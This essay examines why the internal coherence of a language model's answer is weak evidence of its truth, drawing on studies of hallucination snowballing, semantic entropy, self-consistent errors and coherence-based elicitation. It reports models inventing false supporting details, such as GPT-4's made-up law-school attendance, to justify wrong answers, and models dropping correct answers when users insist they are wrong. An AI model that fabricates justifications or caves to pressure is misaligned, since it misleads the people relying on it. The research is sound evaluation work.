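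Wheeler objects that Olsson's witnesses are a peculiar case to generalize from. He and Scheines prove that if independent reports are equally common and equally strong on their own, every pair of them must be equally coherent. Coherence then can't vary separately from the strength of the reports, so we can't learn much from such cases about what it contributes. Wheeler has also suggested asking whether coherence is a sign that the sources are reliable, rather than that their reports are true. Stefan Schubert later proved that no measure of coherence indicates reliability in every case either.

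Huemer also objects to the assumption that coherence depends only on what the witnesses say. Two witnesses who each assert A provide the same content as one witness who asserts it twice, but nobody thinks a witness becomes more credible by repeating himself. Huemer concludes that either coherence depends partly on where the reports come from, or it doesn't always add support.

I think he is right, but the outcome of this debate doesn't affect how to judge a language model's answer. Olsson, Huemer, and Wheeler and Scheines disagree about what support coherence can add when reports are at least partly independent, but they all agree that it adds none when one report is simply made to match another.

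### One source for every sentence

Each token depends on all the text so far, so after a sentence about the gate for the Tarrow reservoir, the model is much more likely to describe how the gate worked than to describe a bakery, whether or not the gate existed. If the model had started with a suspension bridge, the next sentence would probably have been about cables or wind.

Under Huemer's condition, the fit between two sentences is evidence for the earlier one only if the later one is more likely to fit when the earlier one is true. It's hard to see why it would be much more likely, because a model can continue an invented premise about as easily as a true one. The likelihood ratio should therefore be close to 1.

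Some of the agreement in the biography is even more automatic. The model generated the words "seven years later" from the dates, so they match the dates.

The later sentences add to the earlier ones rather than repeating them, so the model is more like a witness who has read an earlier statement and continues the story than like Huemer's witness, who says the same thing twice. However much new material this witness adds, none of it confirms the earlier statement, because the witness would have made it fit even if the statement were false.

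A model may have learned the facts in an answer from several separate texts. The dam could come from a newspaper, the gate from an engineering journal and the death from an obituary. If these texts agree, their agreement is real evidence, much like that of independent witnesses. But a reader can't tell from the answer whether there is any such agreement behind it, because a model trained on all three texts and a model trained on none of them can produce the same four sentences. If the model has a search tool and links to the newspaper and the obituary, the reader can compare the two documents. The evidence then comes from the documents, and how smoothly the answer combines them adds nothing to it.

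Human memory has some of the same weakness. Huemer's review mentions Olsson's point that someone who remembers one thing, correctly or not, is more likely to remember other things that fit it. A person's memories of one evening are therefore not independent reports either, although they usually come from an evening the person lived through.

Agreement among an answer's statements doesn't support them, but a contradiction can be a useful warning because at least one of the statements must be false.

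### A wrong first word and the reasons that follow it

The clearest example of models fitting sentences to an error comes from an experiment on two models that are now old, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions asking whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college, or whether a list of flights connected two cities.

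On these questions, the models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" (98% of the time for ChatGPT and 96% for GPT-4), but the answer was too hard to work out in the single step that produces the first word. So the models often began with the wrong word, which stayed in the text, and the explanation had to continue from it.

GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and explained that it equals 13 × 745. But 9677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. When researchers asked GPT-4 in a new session whether 13 divides 9677, it correctly answered no. Overall, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false explanations when asked about them separately, and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

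In one of the senator questions, GPT-4 was asked whether a senator from New Hampshire had attended the University of Pennsylvania. It began with "Yes" and named John P. Hale. Hale did represent New Hampshire, but he went to Bowdoin College. GPT-4's answer included Bowdoin and his graduation year, then added that he later attended the University of Pennsylvania Law School. This invented detail made the true fact about Bowdoin consistent with the mistaken "Yes". It would probably also make the answer more convincing to a reader, because it explains how Hale could have had two colleges. In a separate session, GPT-4 said that Hale had not attended the University of Pennsylvania.

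Zhang and colleagues report that whenever either model gave a wrong answer, it also gave a justification. Right answers therefore couldn't have been more likely than wrong ones to come with supporting reasons, so the mere presence of such reasons could not have been evidence for any of these answers.

The error rates, 60% for ChatGPT and 83% for GPT-4, are weaker evidence than they seem, because every number in the prime test was prime and the right answer to all the remaining questions was no. A model that tended to give the wrong one of the two answers to either kind of question would fail nearly all the questions of that kind. The same problem affects part of the evidence that the models could recognise their own errors. The right answer to every follow-up question in the prime test was no, so a model that tended to say "no" would appear to recognise its errors. That tendency can't fully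 explain the results, because ChatGPT rejected only 37% of its false factors.

Telling the models to think step by step before answering reduced the error rates to 9% for ChatGPT and 4% for GPT-4. Many current models write out their reasoning first, so they should make this mistake much less often. But what a model writes later also has to fit that reasoning. GPT-4 still gave 58 wrong answers, and 55 of them contained a false claim that it rejected when asked about it separately. In one answer about flights, ChatGPT stated that three flights left a city when only two did. It then listed three, including one that did not exist, and based its next step on that flight.

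### Errors in longer answers

Zhang and colleagues suspected that the same thing happens in ordinary long answers, but they tested only questions with short, checkable answers. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) looked at longer answers from small open models, mostly from the Qwen3 family. He split each answer into claims and checked which were unsupported.

An unsupported claim made the next claim more likely to be unsupported, by a factor of 1.08 for the smallest Qwen3 model tested and 1.71 for one with 8 billion parameters. In the larger model, 29% of the claims that followed a supported claim were unsupported, which implies about 50% for claims that followed an unsupported one.

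This could happen without any error causing another, because some topics are harder and produce more errors throughout. Chakrabarti partly controlled for this by looking only at answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, and the pattern remained. He also ran a stronger model alongside each model as it wrote and, where the two disagreed sharply, reduced the probability of the tokens on which their disagreement was most unusual. This cut the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. Intervening only in the gap between an unsupported claim and the next claim prevented 21% to 60% of the errors that would have followed.

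The intervention is better evidence of cause and effect than the correlation. However, it uses the stronger model's probabilities, so some of the improvement may come from that model's knowledge. Chakrabarti tried to prevent this by holding the average disagreement between the models constant. His paper is a preprint from a small company, and larger commercial models may behave differently.

On one set of questions, the share of unsupported claims in answers from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from about 11% at the start to about 28% at the end. For the smallest model, it rose from 63% to about 72%. The bigger model got worse faster relative to where it started, but it was more reliable throughout, so his headline claim that bigger models are less reliable is also misleading. In both models, the later sentences, which seem to back up the first one, were more likely to be wrong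 than it was.

Because errors cluster, a reader who checks one claim in an answer learns something about the claims near it. If the reader checks a claim from the 8-billion-parameter model and finds it supported, the next claim has about a 71% chance of being supported. If the checked claim is unsupported, the chance is about 50%. A reader who only notices that the claims fit together doesn't get this information.

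### Fit with what the reader already knows

A reader can't use internal coherence to work out which of several coherent stories is true. Philosophers call this the alternative systems objection. If we moved Pellering's reservoir to Wales, made him a canal engineer and shifted all the dates by ten years, the new biography would be just as coherent as the old one. At most one of the two could be true, and in this case both are false.

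An answer may also fit things the reader already knew. Someone who knows that Dundee had shipyards will find it natural that a Scottish engineer learned his trade in one. This feels much like noticing that the answer's sentences fit each other, but it is a different kind of evidence, because the reader's knowledge did not come from the model. The reader can use that knowledge to check the answer, since a false claim can conflict with it.

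The check is more useful when more false claims would fail it, which depends on how much the reader knows. In these made-up figures, both readers start out 80% confident.

| | General reader | Historian of reservoirs |
|---|---|---|
| True claims that fit what the reader knows | 99% | 98% |
| False claims that fit what the reader knows | 96% | 40% |
| Confidence if the claim fits | 80.5% | 91% |
| Confidence if the claim clashes | 50% | 12% |

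The general reader learns almost nothing when a claim fits, because nearly every false claim would fit as well. A clash is informative for both readers, but the general reader will rarely see one.

A language model's errors are especially likely to pass this check, because training pushes the model towards text that is typical of its subject, and what a general reader knows about a subject is mostly what is typical of it. If the model has no record of where an engineer trained, it will tend to name a place where other engineers of his time and country trained. A historian might catch the mistake, but readers who know less about the subject, and so have more need to ask, are less likely to.

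Kalai and colleagues also asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the right title or year. Someone who knows that Kalai is a computer scientist could have rejected a title about medieval poetry, but that knowledge wouldn't help them spot a wrong title about algorithms, which is the kind of wrong title a model is likely to produce.

The check also loses its value if the reader's knowledge and the answer come from the same source. If both come from a popular myth, they will agree, just as two witnesses who heard the same rumour would. The check has the same problem if the reader learned the background from an earlier answer by the same model.

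Sometimes the reader supplies the agreement without noticing. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier findings that models tend to give false answers to questions that contain a false assumption, such as which linguist invented the lightbulb. Someone who half remembers that Pellering worked on the Tarrow dam might ask what he did there. If the answer places him at Tarrow, that doesn't confirm the memory, because the person had already placed him there in the question. Asking where Pellering worked, without mentioning Tarrow, would be a better test, since the model could then name somewhere else.

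## What agreement between repeated answers shows

Within one answer, the model makes each sentence fit the earlier ones, but a new session starts without them. If someone asks in ten separate sessions where Hugh Pellering learned his trade, the earlier answers don't influence the later ones. Agreement among all ten shows that the model tends to give that answer, but the answer may still be false.

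### Repeatability and accuracy

Repeatability is how closely repeated measurements agree with each other, and accuracy is how close they come to the true value. Random error changes from one measurement to the next, so repetition exposes it and averaging reduces it. Systematic error is the same every time, so repetition does neither. If every reading has a systematic error b, plus a random error with standard deviation σ, the average of n readings has

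expected squared error = b² + σ²/n

and taking more readings shrinks only the second term.

Millikan's oil drops are a good example. His 1913 paper on 58 drops gave e as 4.774 ± 0.009. The modern value is 4.803, so he was wrong by about three times his stated uncertainty, mainly because his figure for the viscosity of air was slightly too low. He used that figure for every drop, which lowered every result by about the same proportion, so the results agreed as well as they would have with the right figure. Measuring four times as many drops would have halved the random error in the average but would not have reduced the error from the viscosity.

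A language model's answers to the same question can differ because it draws each token at random. If it has learned nothing about where an engineer trained, it may spread its probability over several towns, and repeating the question will produce different answers. But what the model learned in training is the same in every session. If it learned from a misprint in a county history that a bridge opened in 1887, it will probably answer 1887 every time.

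Agreement also depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the most likely token, so ten answers will normally be identical whether or not the model has learned the fact. Agreement is therefore informative only when the temperature is high enough to give the answers a real chance of differing.

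### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned repeated asking into a score with three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times, at a temperature of 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A second model compares them, and two answers belong together if each implies the other, as "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" do in reply to the same question.
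3. Calculate the entropy over the groups.

The formula for the last step is

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) · ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of the probability that falls in group c. The standard version gets these shares from the probabilities that the model gave to the sampled answers. A simpler version just counts the answers in each group, which is useful when a company doesn't reveal its model's probabilities.

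Here is the simpler version applied to two questions, with made-up answers.

| Question | Ten answers, grouped by meaning | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Where did Hugh Pellering learn his trade? | Dundee 4, Glasgow 3, Leith 2, Greenock 1 | 1.28 |
| When did the bridge open? | 1887 ten times | 0 |

The highest possible score for ten answers is ln 10, or 2.30, so 1.28 is a clear warning. (The three different birthdays a model gave for Adam Kalai would score ln 3, or 1.10, the highest possible for three answers.) The answers about the bridge get the lowest possible score, although 1887 is wrong. The score would have been the same if the county history had printed the right year.

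A model's answers can also all agree when the claim appears nowhere in the texts it learned from. Suppose those texts don't include where Pellering trained, but the model gives Dundee a probability of 95% because such men usually trained there in those texts. All ten answers will then be Dundee about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). The score measures how concentrated the model's probability is, which can result from a stereotype as well as from a fact.

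Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong. They use "confabulation" only for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Their example is a model that sometimes gave the right target for the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes a closely related wrong one. The wider definition used so far doesn't require the error to be arbitrary, so the Dundee guess still counts as a confabulation, but semantic entropy would usually miss it.

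The grouping step can go wrong too. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The software put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation.

The original tests covered six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families and five sets of questions. Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which counts different wordings as different answers. A method that asked the model to assess its own answer reached 0.698.

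Longer texts need more preparation because two biographies of the same man may mention different facts. For 21 short biographies by GPT-4, the researchers split the text into 150 claims, had a model write questions that each claim might answer, and generated three new answers to every question. The claim that Pellering retired in 1931 might become "When did Hugh Pellering retire?" If the answers differ, the year is suspect. But the question assumes that Pellering existed, so consistent answers would be poor evidence that he did.

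### Later results are mixed

Three studies from 2026 tested semantic entropy again: *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, *Does the Ranking Hold?*, and *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues). For studies that used several sets of questions, the table gives the lowest and highest AUROC.

| Study | Model | AUROC of semantic entropy |
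|---|---|---|
| *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* | Qwen3 4B | 0.65–0.84 |
| | Gemma 3 4B | 0.70–0.78 |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.69–0.88 |
| *Does the Ranking Hold?* | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.69 |
| | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.89 |
| Villani and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 0.53–0.77 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 0.53–0.65 |

Some of the variation comes from how people run the test. Two of the studies tested Llama 3.2 3B on questions from the same trivia collection and got scores of 0.88 and 0.69. The conditions can't have been comparable, because the model answered 64% of the questions correctly in the first study and 6% in the second. The second study had only twelve correct answers, so its 0.69 could plausibly be anything from 0.50 to 0.86. In that study, a simple count of shared words did better on the same model, at 0.84, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

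The GPT-4o-mini results are more discouraging, because semantic entropy did worse than perplexity on all eight sets of questions. By my arithmetic, semantic entropy averaged 0.58 and perplexity 0.67, even though perplexity needs only one answer and its token probabilities. A small model graded the answers in this study, and its mistakes may have lowered both methods' scores.

Qwen3 and Gemma 3 date from 2025, and the other models in the table are older. All of them are small by current standards, so the table provides little evidence about the largest models of 2026.

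### Errors that repeat

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the errors that comparing repeated answers should miss in *Too Consistent to Detect*. For every question that a model got wrong, they drew 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. They called the error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original wrong answer, and inconsistent otherwise. They then tested how well several methods could tell each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the range of results across four models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families and two sets of questions.

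| Method | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Model's assessment of its own answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the other set of questions | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

The sharp drop in the first row follows largely from how the researchers selected the errors. They kept only errors on which the samples were unanimous, and unanimous samples have a semantic entropy of zero. Suppose a share u of the correct answers is also unanimous. A random error then has the same entropy as a random correct answer with probability u, and lower entropy otherwise. The AUROC counts a tie as half and lower entropy for the error as zero, so it equals u/2 and can't exceed 0.5. A measured value of 0.44 would mean that about 88% of the correct answers were unanimous.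 A few of the measured values are slightly above 0.5, probably because semantic entropy was computed from ten samples, and these weren't always unanimous on the same questions.

The second row has a milder form of the same problem, since an answer that a model gives every time will tend to have a high probability. The other two rows are more informative because their methods don't count how often an answer recurs. For self-assessment, the researchers showed the model its answer and measured the probability it gave to "True". The probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, trained on answers already marked right or wrong. Both methods still did worse on self-consistent errors. These errors seem to resemble correct answers inside the model as well as in its output.

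Tan and colleagues also counted errors across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. This changes how much evidence unanimous answers provide. In these made-up figures, each model answers 1,000 questions.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers: unanimous, scattered | 400, 240 | 750, 110 |
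| Wrong answers: unanimous, scattered | 60, 300 | 60, 80 |
| Likelihood ratio of a unanimous answer | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Confidence before asking again | 64% | 86% |
| Confidence if the answers are unanimous | 87% | 93% |

A unanimous answer from the larger model is more trustworthy, but mainly because that model is right more often to begin with. Repeating the question helps less with the larger model than with the smaller one, though it is worthwhile with both. Scattered answers are a serious warning, since only 44% of them are correct for the smaller model and 58% for the larger.

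Comparing answers from a different model may reveal errors that repeating the question to one model misses. When Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave the same wrong answer to a question, Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. A second model is a more independent check than repetition, although two models that learned the same popular myth would still agree on it. Part of the difference is also due to the Llama model being five times bigger and probably storing more facts.

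To use the difference, Tan and colleagues gave the answer to a second model and trained another probe on that model's internal activity. In one test on self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B, adding the 70-billion-parameter Llama raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.879, and adding a Llama with only 3 billion parameters raised it to 0.845. The probe on the smaller Llama alone did slightly worse than the original probe, so at least some of the gain seems to come from using a different model rather than a better one.

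They leave the causes of self-consistent errors open. Misconceptions in the training data are one possibility, and biases from later training are another.

### Coherence across many questions

Repeating a question tests one belief at a time. We could instead ask a model thousands of different questions and look for the most consistent set of answers. This is the strongest case for treating coherence as evidence of truth, because a false answer that fits its own explanation may still contradict the model's answers to other questions.

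Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, built a training method on this idea. (Jiaxin Wen also led the earlier study in which preference training made wrong answers more convincing.) They start from a pretrained model and a pile of claims, such as worked solutions to school maths problems, with no answer key. The aim is to label every claim true or false. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization, gives each complete set of labels a score:

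score = α × Σ log P(label | its claim and all the other labelled claims) − number of contradictions

The sum measures mutual predictability, which is how well the model can predict each label from all the others. It is high when the labels follow a single idea the model has learned. Labelling every answer true would also make the labels predictable, so the second term penalises contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one problem as true. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms.

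The algorithm can't try every possible set of labels because there are far too many, so it searches. It starts with about eight random labels, then repeatedly picks a claim and gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, given the other labels. It repairs any contradictions and keeps the change if the score goes up. Early in the search, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score to avoid getting stuck.

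A small example in the paper has four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests.

There are 16 ways to label the four claims true or false. Only four avoid contradiction, because exactly one claim in each pair can be true. Two of those four favour honest behaviour in one pair and dishonest behaviour in the other, which makes the labels hard to predict from each other. The remaining two are exact opposites, one favouring honesty and correct code and the other favouring lying and cheating. Both are equally consistent, so logic alone can't determine which one the model produces. It produces the first because of what it learned about the word "harmless" from human-written text.

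After the search, the researchers trained Llama models on the resulting labels and tested them on new examples.

| Task | Comparison labels | Accuracy with comparison labels | Accuracy with coherent labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to maths problems | Correct answers | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Judging claims about common misconceptions | Correct answers | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | Correct answers | 80.5% | 79.7% |
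| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | Crowdworkers' choices | 65.5% | 68.0% |

Training on coherent labels was nearly as good as training on an answer key, and on the last task it beat the crowdworkers' labels. Wen and colleagues at first thought the results were too good to be true, so they reran the experiment on files with the answers removed, and one of them replicated it with separate code and another model. They also asked GPT-4o for each label ten times and took the majority, but training on those labels gave only 81.9% on the misconceptions. GPT-4o is a different model, so this doesn't isolate the effect of coherence, but repeated asking wasn't enough to match training on coherent labels.

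They also used a version of the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant scored about as well overall as one trained with human labels, but better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding.

The method works only if the idea it is meant to find is already prominent in what the model has learned. To show this, the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to pick the better poem. The method did no better than guessing. The models may also have seen some of the test material in training, but they scored only 48% on the maths and 60% on the misconceptions when simply asked, which counts against this.

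*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It treats the pretrained model as a starting set of expectations about which answers go together, and argues that this set is the best available because it comes from the largest available sample of data. On this account, the search uses no labels, but the process as a whole is partly supervised by the training text. I find this convincing as an explanation of where the information comes from. It also means that coherence can't supply information the text lacked. If no text recorded where Pellering trained, searching for the most coherent answer would only find the most typical one.

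### Other things that are consistent

The main objection is older than the method. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) proposed that truth has consistency properties that few other features of a language model share. Its technique, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into a pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It then trains a probe on the model's internal activity to give each version a probability of being true, p₊ and p₋, that makes this loss as small as possible:

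loss = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + [the smaller of p₊ and p₋]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when either probability is zero. A probe that gave every true statement a probability of 1 and every false statement a probability of 0 would make both terms zero.

Many features other than truth would also minimise the loss, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. Take any yes-or-no feature of the question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. Let h be 1 if the question has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and set p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h. The first term becomes (h − h)², which is zero, and the smaller of h and 1 − h is also zero, so the loss can't distinguish whether the answer is true from whether the number of letters is even.

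The proof shows that such probes exist but not that training will find them, so the researchers ran experiments. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. The accuracy of probes meant to detect whether a review was positive fell to chance, and many of them sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. When the prompt mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the review, the probes' output matched Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues expect stricter consistency tests to have a similar weakness, because representing the beliefs of political groups, superstitious people and famous individuals helps a model predict text from the internet, and each of those sets of beliefs may be about as consistent as the truth.

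Wen and colleagues reply that mutual predictability deals with this problem, and their method scores 90.9% on the misconceptions, against 63.0% for contrast-consistent search. Mutual predictability does rule out labels based on the number of letters, because a model would be unlikely to infer that the labels depend on it. It is less clear that it rules out labels based on a political outlook, since those would be very predictable from one another.

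Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of case in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They didn't run Wen and colleagues' search, but they included a method that needs less compute, which repeatedly relabels examples using the model's previous labels and which earlier work had found to be about as accurate. When they asked for the factual correctness of politicians' statements and similar claims, nearly all the methods gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. On maths problems, adding a note that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Adding extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than five, presumably because punctuation is less salient to the model.

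The methods' confidence was also about as high on political value judgements, which have no factual answer, as on maths. People would most want to use these methods where they have no answer key, so a method could follow the wrong feature without anyone noticing.

A few answers from outside the model can make its predictions more accurate. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) used Wen and colleagues' algorithm to predict how different groups of people would answer a survey, so the coherent labels described a point of view rather than facts. For the three groups with the worst predictions, the researchers supplied the real answers to the four questions where the algorithm's predictions were least certain, then ran it again. Accuracy rose for all three groups, by 33% for Nigeria, while the coherence of the labels fell.

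## Signs of confabulation in the text itself

Asking a model the same question several times or examining its internal activity can help expose an error, but most readers have only one answer to look at. The clearest warning sign within that answer is a contradiction.

If finding a contradiction in a text is evidence of error, finding none must be some evidence of accuracy. A reader's confidence before checking has to equal the average of their confidence after each possible result, weighted by how likely that result is. So if finding a contradiction would lower their confidence, finding none must raise it, though perhaps only slightly.

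Suppose that 20% of a model's answers are false, and that 5% of the false answers and 0.5% of the true ones contradict themselves. (A true answer here is one whose main claim is right, so it can still contradict itself about something else.) Among 1,000 answers, we would get these numbers:

| | False answers | True answers | Share that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a contradiction | 10 | 4 | 71% |
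| Without a contradiction | 190 | 796 | 19.3% |
| All answers | 200 | 800 | 20% |

A contradiction raises the probability that an answer is false from 20% to 71%, but the absence of one lowers it only to 19.3%, because nearly all false answers are also free of contradictions.

Finding no contradiction in an answer would be stronger evidence that it is true if false answers contradicted themselves more often. If 60% of them did, an answer without a contradiction would have only a 9% chance of being false. Barristers try to make contradictions more likely in cross-examination by asking a witness about the same evening in several ways, which gives an invented story more chances to contradict itself.

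### Contradictions that researchers drew out

Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, ran a similar test on four models that are now old. They had each model write short encyclopedia-style descriptions of 30 subjects. Then, for each sentence, they gave the model the preceding text and asked it to write the sentence again, telling it what the sentence should be about but not the answer.

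In one description, ChatGPT wrote that the computer scientist William T. Freeman was born on 15 August 1955. When the researchers gave it the same opening and asked for a next sentence about his birth, it gave the year as 1960. His Wikipedia page gave 1957, so both answers were wrong.

This method produced contradictions for 15.7% of GPT-4's sentences, 17.7% of ChatGPT's, 19.0% of Llama 2 70B's and 22.9% of Vicuna 13B's. These rates measure how often a model changed a sentence when asked for it again, which is closer to semantic entropy than to anything a reader can see in one answer. Someone who asked ChatGPT about Freeman would have seen only one date of birth, and the description would have looked consistent. Mündler and colleagues left contradictions between different parts of a text to future work.

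The method also flagged 18.2% of ChatGPT's answers to short factual questions and 38.0% of Llama 2's. When the models received search results, the rates fell to 12.7% and 21.5%. Between 74% and 84% of the flagged pairs were real contradictions.

The method can reveal an error without a reference source. This is useful because the researchers couldn't resolve 35% of ChatGPT's contradictions in the descriptions using Wikipedia or a web search. But a contradiction doesn't show which version, if either, is right. In 63% of ChatGPT's contradictions, both were false.

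A cruder way to question a model is to tell it "You are wrong!" and see whether it changes its answer. *Certainty robustness* (2026) reports results for several newer models, including these three. The last column shows how many right answers the model replaced with wrong ones.

| Model | Right answers before | Right answers after | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 166 | 14 (8%) |
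| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 114 | 30 (23%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 49 | 93 (71%) |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned most of its right answers, so when it backs down, that is poor evidence that its first answer was wrong. Backing down might be stronger evidence from Gemini 3 Pro, though these counts don't show how often any of the models swapped one wrong answer for another. A reader who learned from one of these models what a change of answer means could easily misjudge another.

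### Contradictions that nobody asked for

In *Beyond Correctness*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for contradictions in ordinary final answers. They gave 25 models 2,415 questions about images, once with a reasoning stage before the answer and once without. Another model judged whether each answer contradicted itself. On average, 2.74% of answers did, but the rate varied widely. For Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, it was 34% with the reasoning stage. For GPT-5.5, it was 0.14% with reasoning and 0.75% without.

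With reasoning, GPT-5.5 got 25.1% of the questions wrong. Even if every answer that contradicted itself was wrong, such answers would make up less than 0.6% of its wrong answers. Finding no contradiction in an answer would then lower the probability that it was wrong from 25.1% to 25.0%, an even smaller change than in the made-up example.

These rates are rough. On a separate set of responses, human annotators agreed with only about 54% of the contradictions the judge reported. The researchers counted contradictions inside draft reasoning left in an answer as a different fault. They also selected questions that tended to produce badly written answers, so the rates for everyday questions may be lower.

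Long fiction is a good test of how consistent invented text can be, because the model makes up nearly everything in it. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked models for 2,000 stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and used an automatic checker to look for contradictions. GPT-5's stories averaged about 9,000 words and 0.09 detected contradictions, so the checker found none in at least 91% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's stories were about as long and averaged 0.37.

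The checker found only 55% of the 1,000 contradictions that the researchers planted in 200 stories, so the true rates may be nearly twice as high if the planted contradictions were typical. Two professional web novelists found 17%. They earned a dollar a story and read all 200 in two days, so a more patient reader would probably do better.

A contradiction is harder to notice when the conflicting passages are far apart. When a story gave conflicting dates or times, the two passages were separated by about 30% of the story's length on average, or roughly 2,700 words in a 9,000-word story.

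If the reader in the made-up example also noticed only 17% of contradictions, noticing none would lower the probability of falsehood from 20% to 19.9%.

### Hedging and stated confidence

A model can state how sure it is of an answer, either in words ("I believe", "probably") or as a figure. It is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of the answers it labels "90% sure" are right. But good calibration isn't enough to help a reader find the false answers. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, gets 800 right and labels every answer "80% sure". The model is well calibrated, but the 200 false answers have the same label as the true ones.

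| | Stated confidence | Number of answers | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 1,000 | 80% |
| Model B | 99% | 800 | 90% |
| Model B | 95% | 200 | 40% |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives every answer the same figure. Model B is badly overconfident, but its AUROC is 0.75 because it gives the lower figure to 120 of its 200 wrong answers. Someone new to Model B would be reassured by "95% sure", which someone familiar with it would treat as a serious warning.

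Verbal hedges have the same limitation. They are evidence only if the model uses them more often when it is wrong, and readers can't learn that from a single answer. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, older models' explanations conveyed much less about whether an answer was correct than the models' own probabilities did. Anthropic likewise found that Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, often answered confidently despite being uncertain. Both findings are reasons not to trust a confident tone, though neither gives an AUROC for hedging in a current model.

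Instructions can also change the tone. Hosking and colleagues made a model sound cautious or authoritative by adding a hidden instruction, and a business can do the same in a system prompt. Developers might train a model to write cautiously about medicine whether or not it has learned the relevant facts. A hedge is therefore most informative when the same model, under the same instructions, hedges some answers on a topic but not others.

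Hedging also makes accuracy harder to measure, because it changes the claim. If Pellering was born in 1873, "Pellering was probably born around 1871" could be marked correct, but "Pellering was born in 1871" could not. Hedged answers will therefore look more accurate in a study whose graders are generous with vague answers than in one whose graders are strict.

### Longer answers are more often wrong

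The length of an answer is a modest sign of error. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested two small models on three sets of factual questions, prompting them for concise answers. Wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones and to vary more in length. The table gives the average AUROC for several signs, including semantic entropy for comparison.

| Sign | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
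| Length of one answer | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Average length of repeated answers | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Variation in length among repeated answers | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Only the first row applies to a reader who has a single answer. If we assume a bell curve, as we did for human testimony, an AUROC of 0.68 means that an answer shorter than the midpoint has a likelihood ratio of about 1.7. This conversion is rough because lengths don't follow a bell curve. A reader who started 80% confident would be about 87% confident after seeing a shorter answer and 70% after a longer one.

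Part of this effect may come from refusals, which the researchers counted as errors. A correct answer to a trivia question may be a single name, while "I don't have enough information to answer that" has eight words. Readers can recognise a refusal without measuring its length, so length may be a less useful sign to them than it appears from the figures.

The researchers did avoid another source of bias. Many earlier studies scored answers by how many words they shared with a reference answer, which gave low scores to correct answers of more than 100 tokens. The figures in the table are instead based on a model's judgments of whether the answers were correct.

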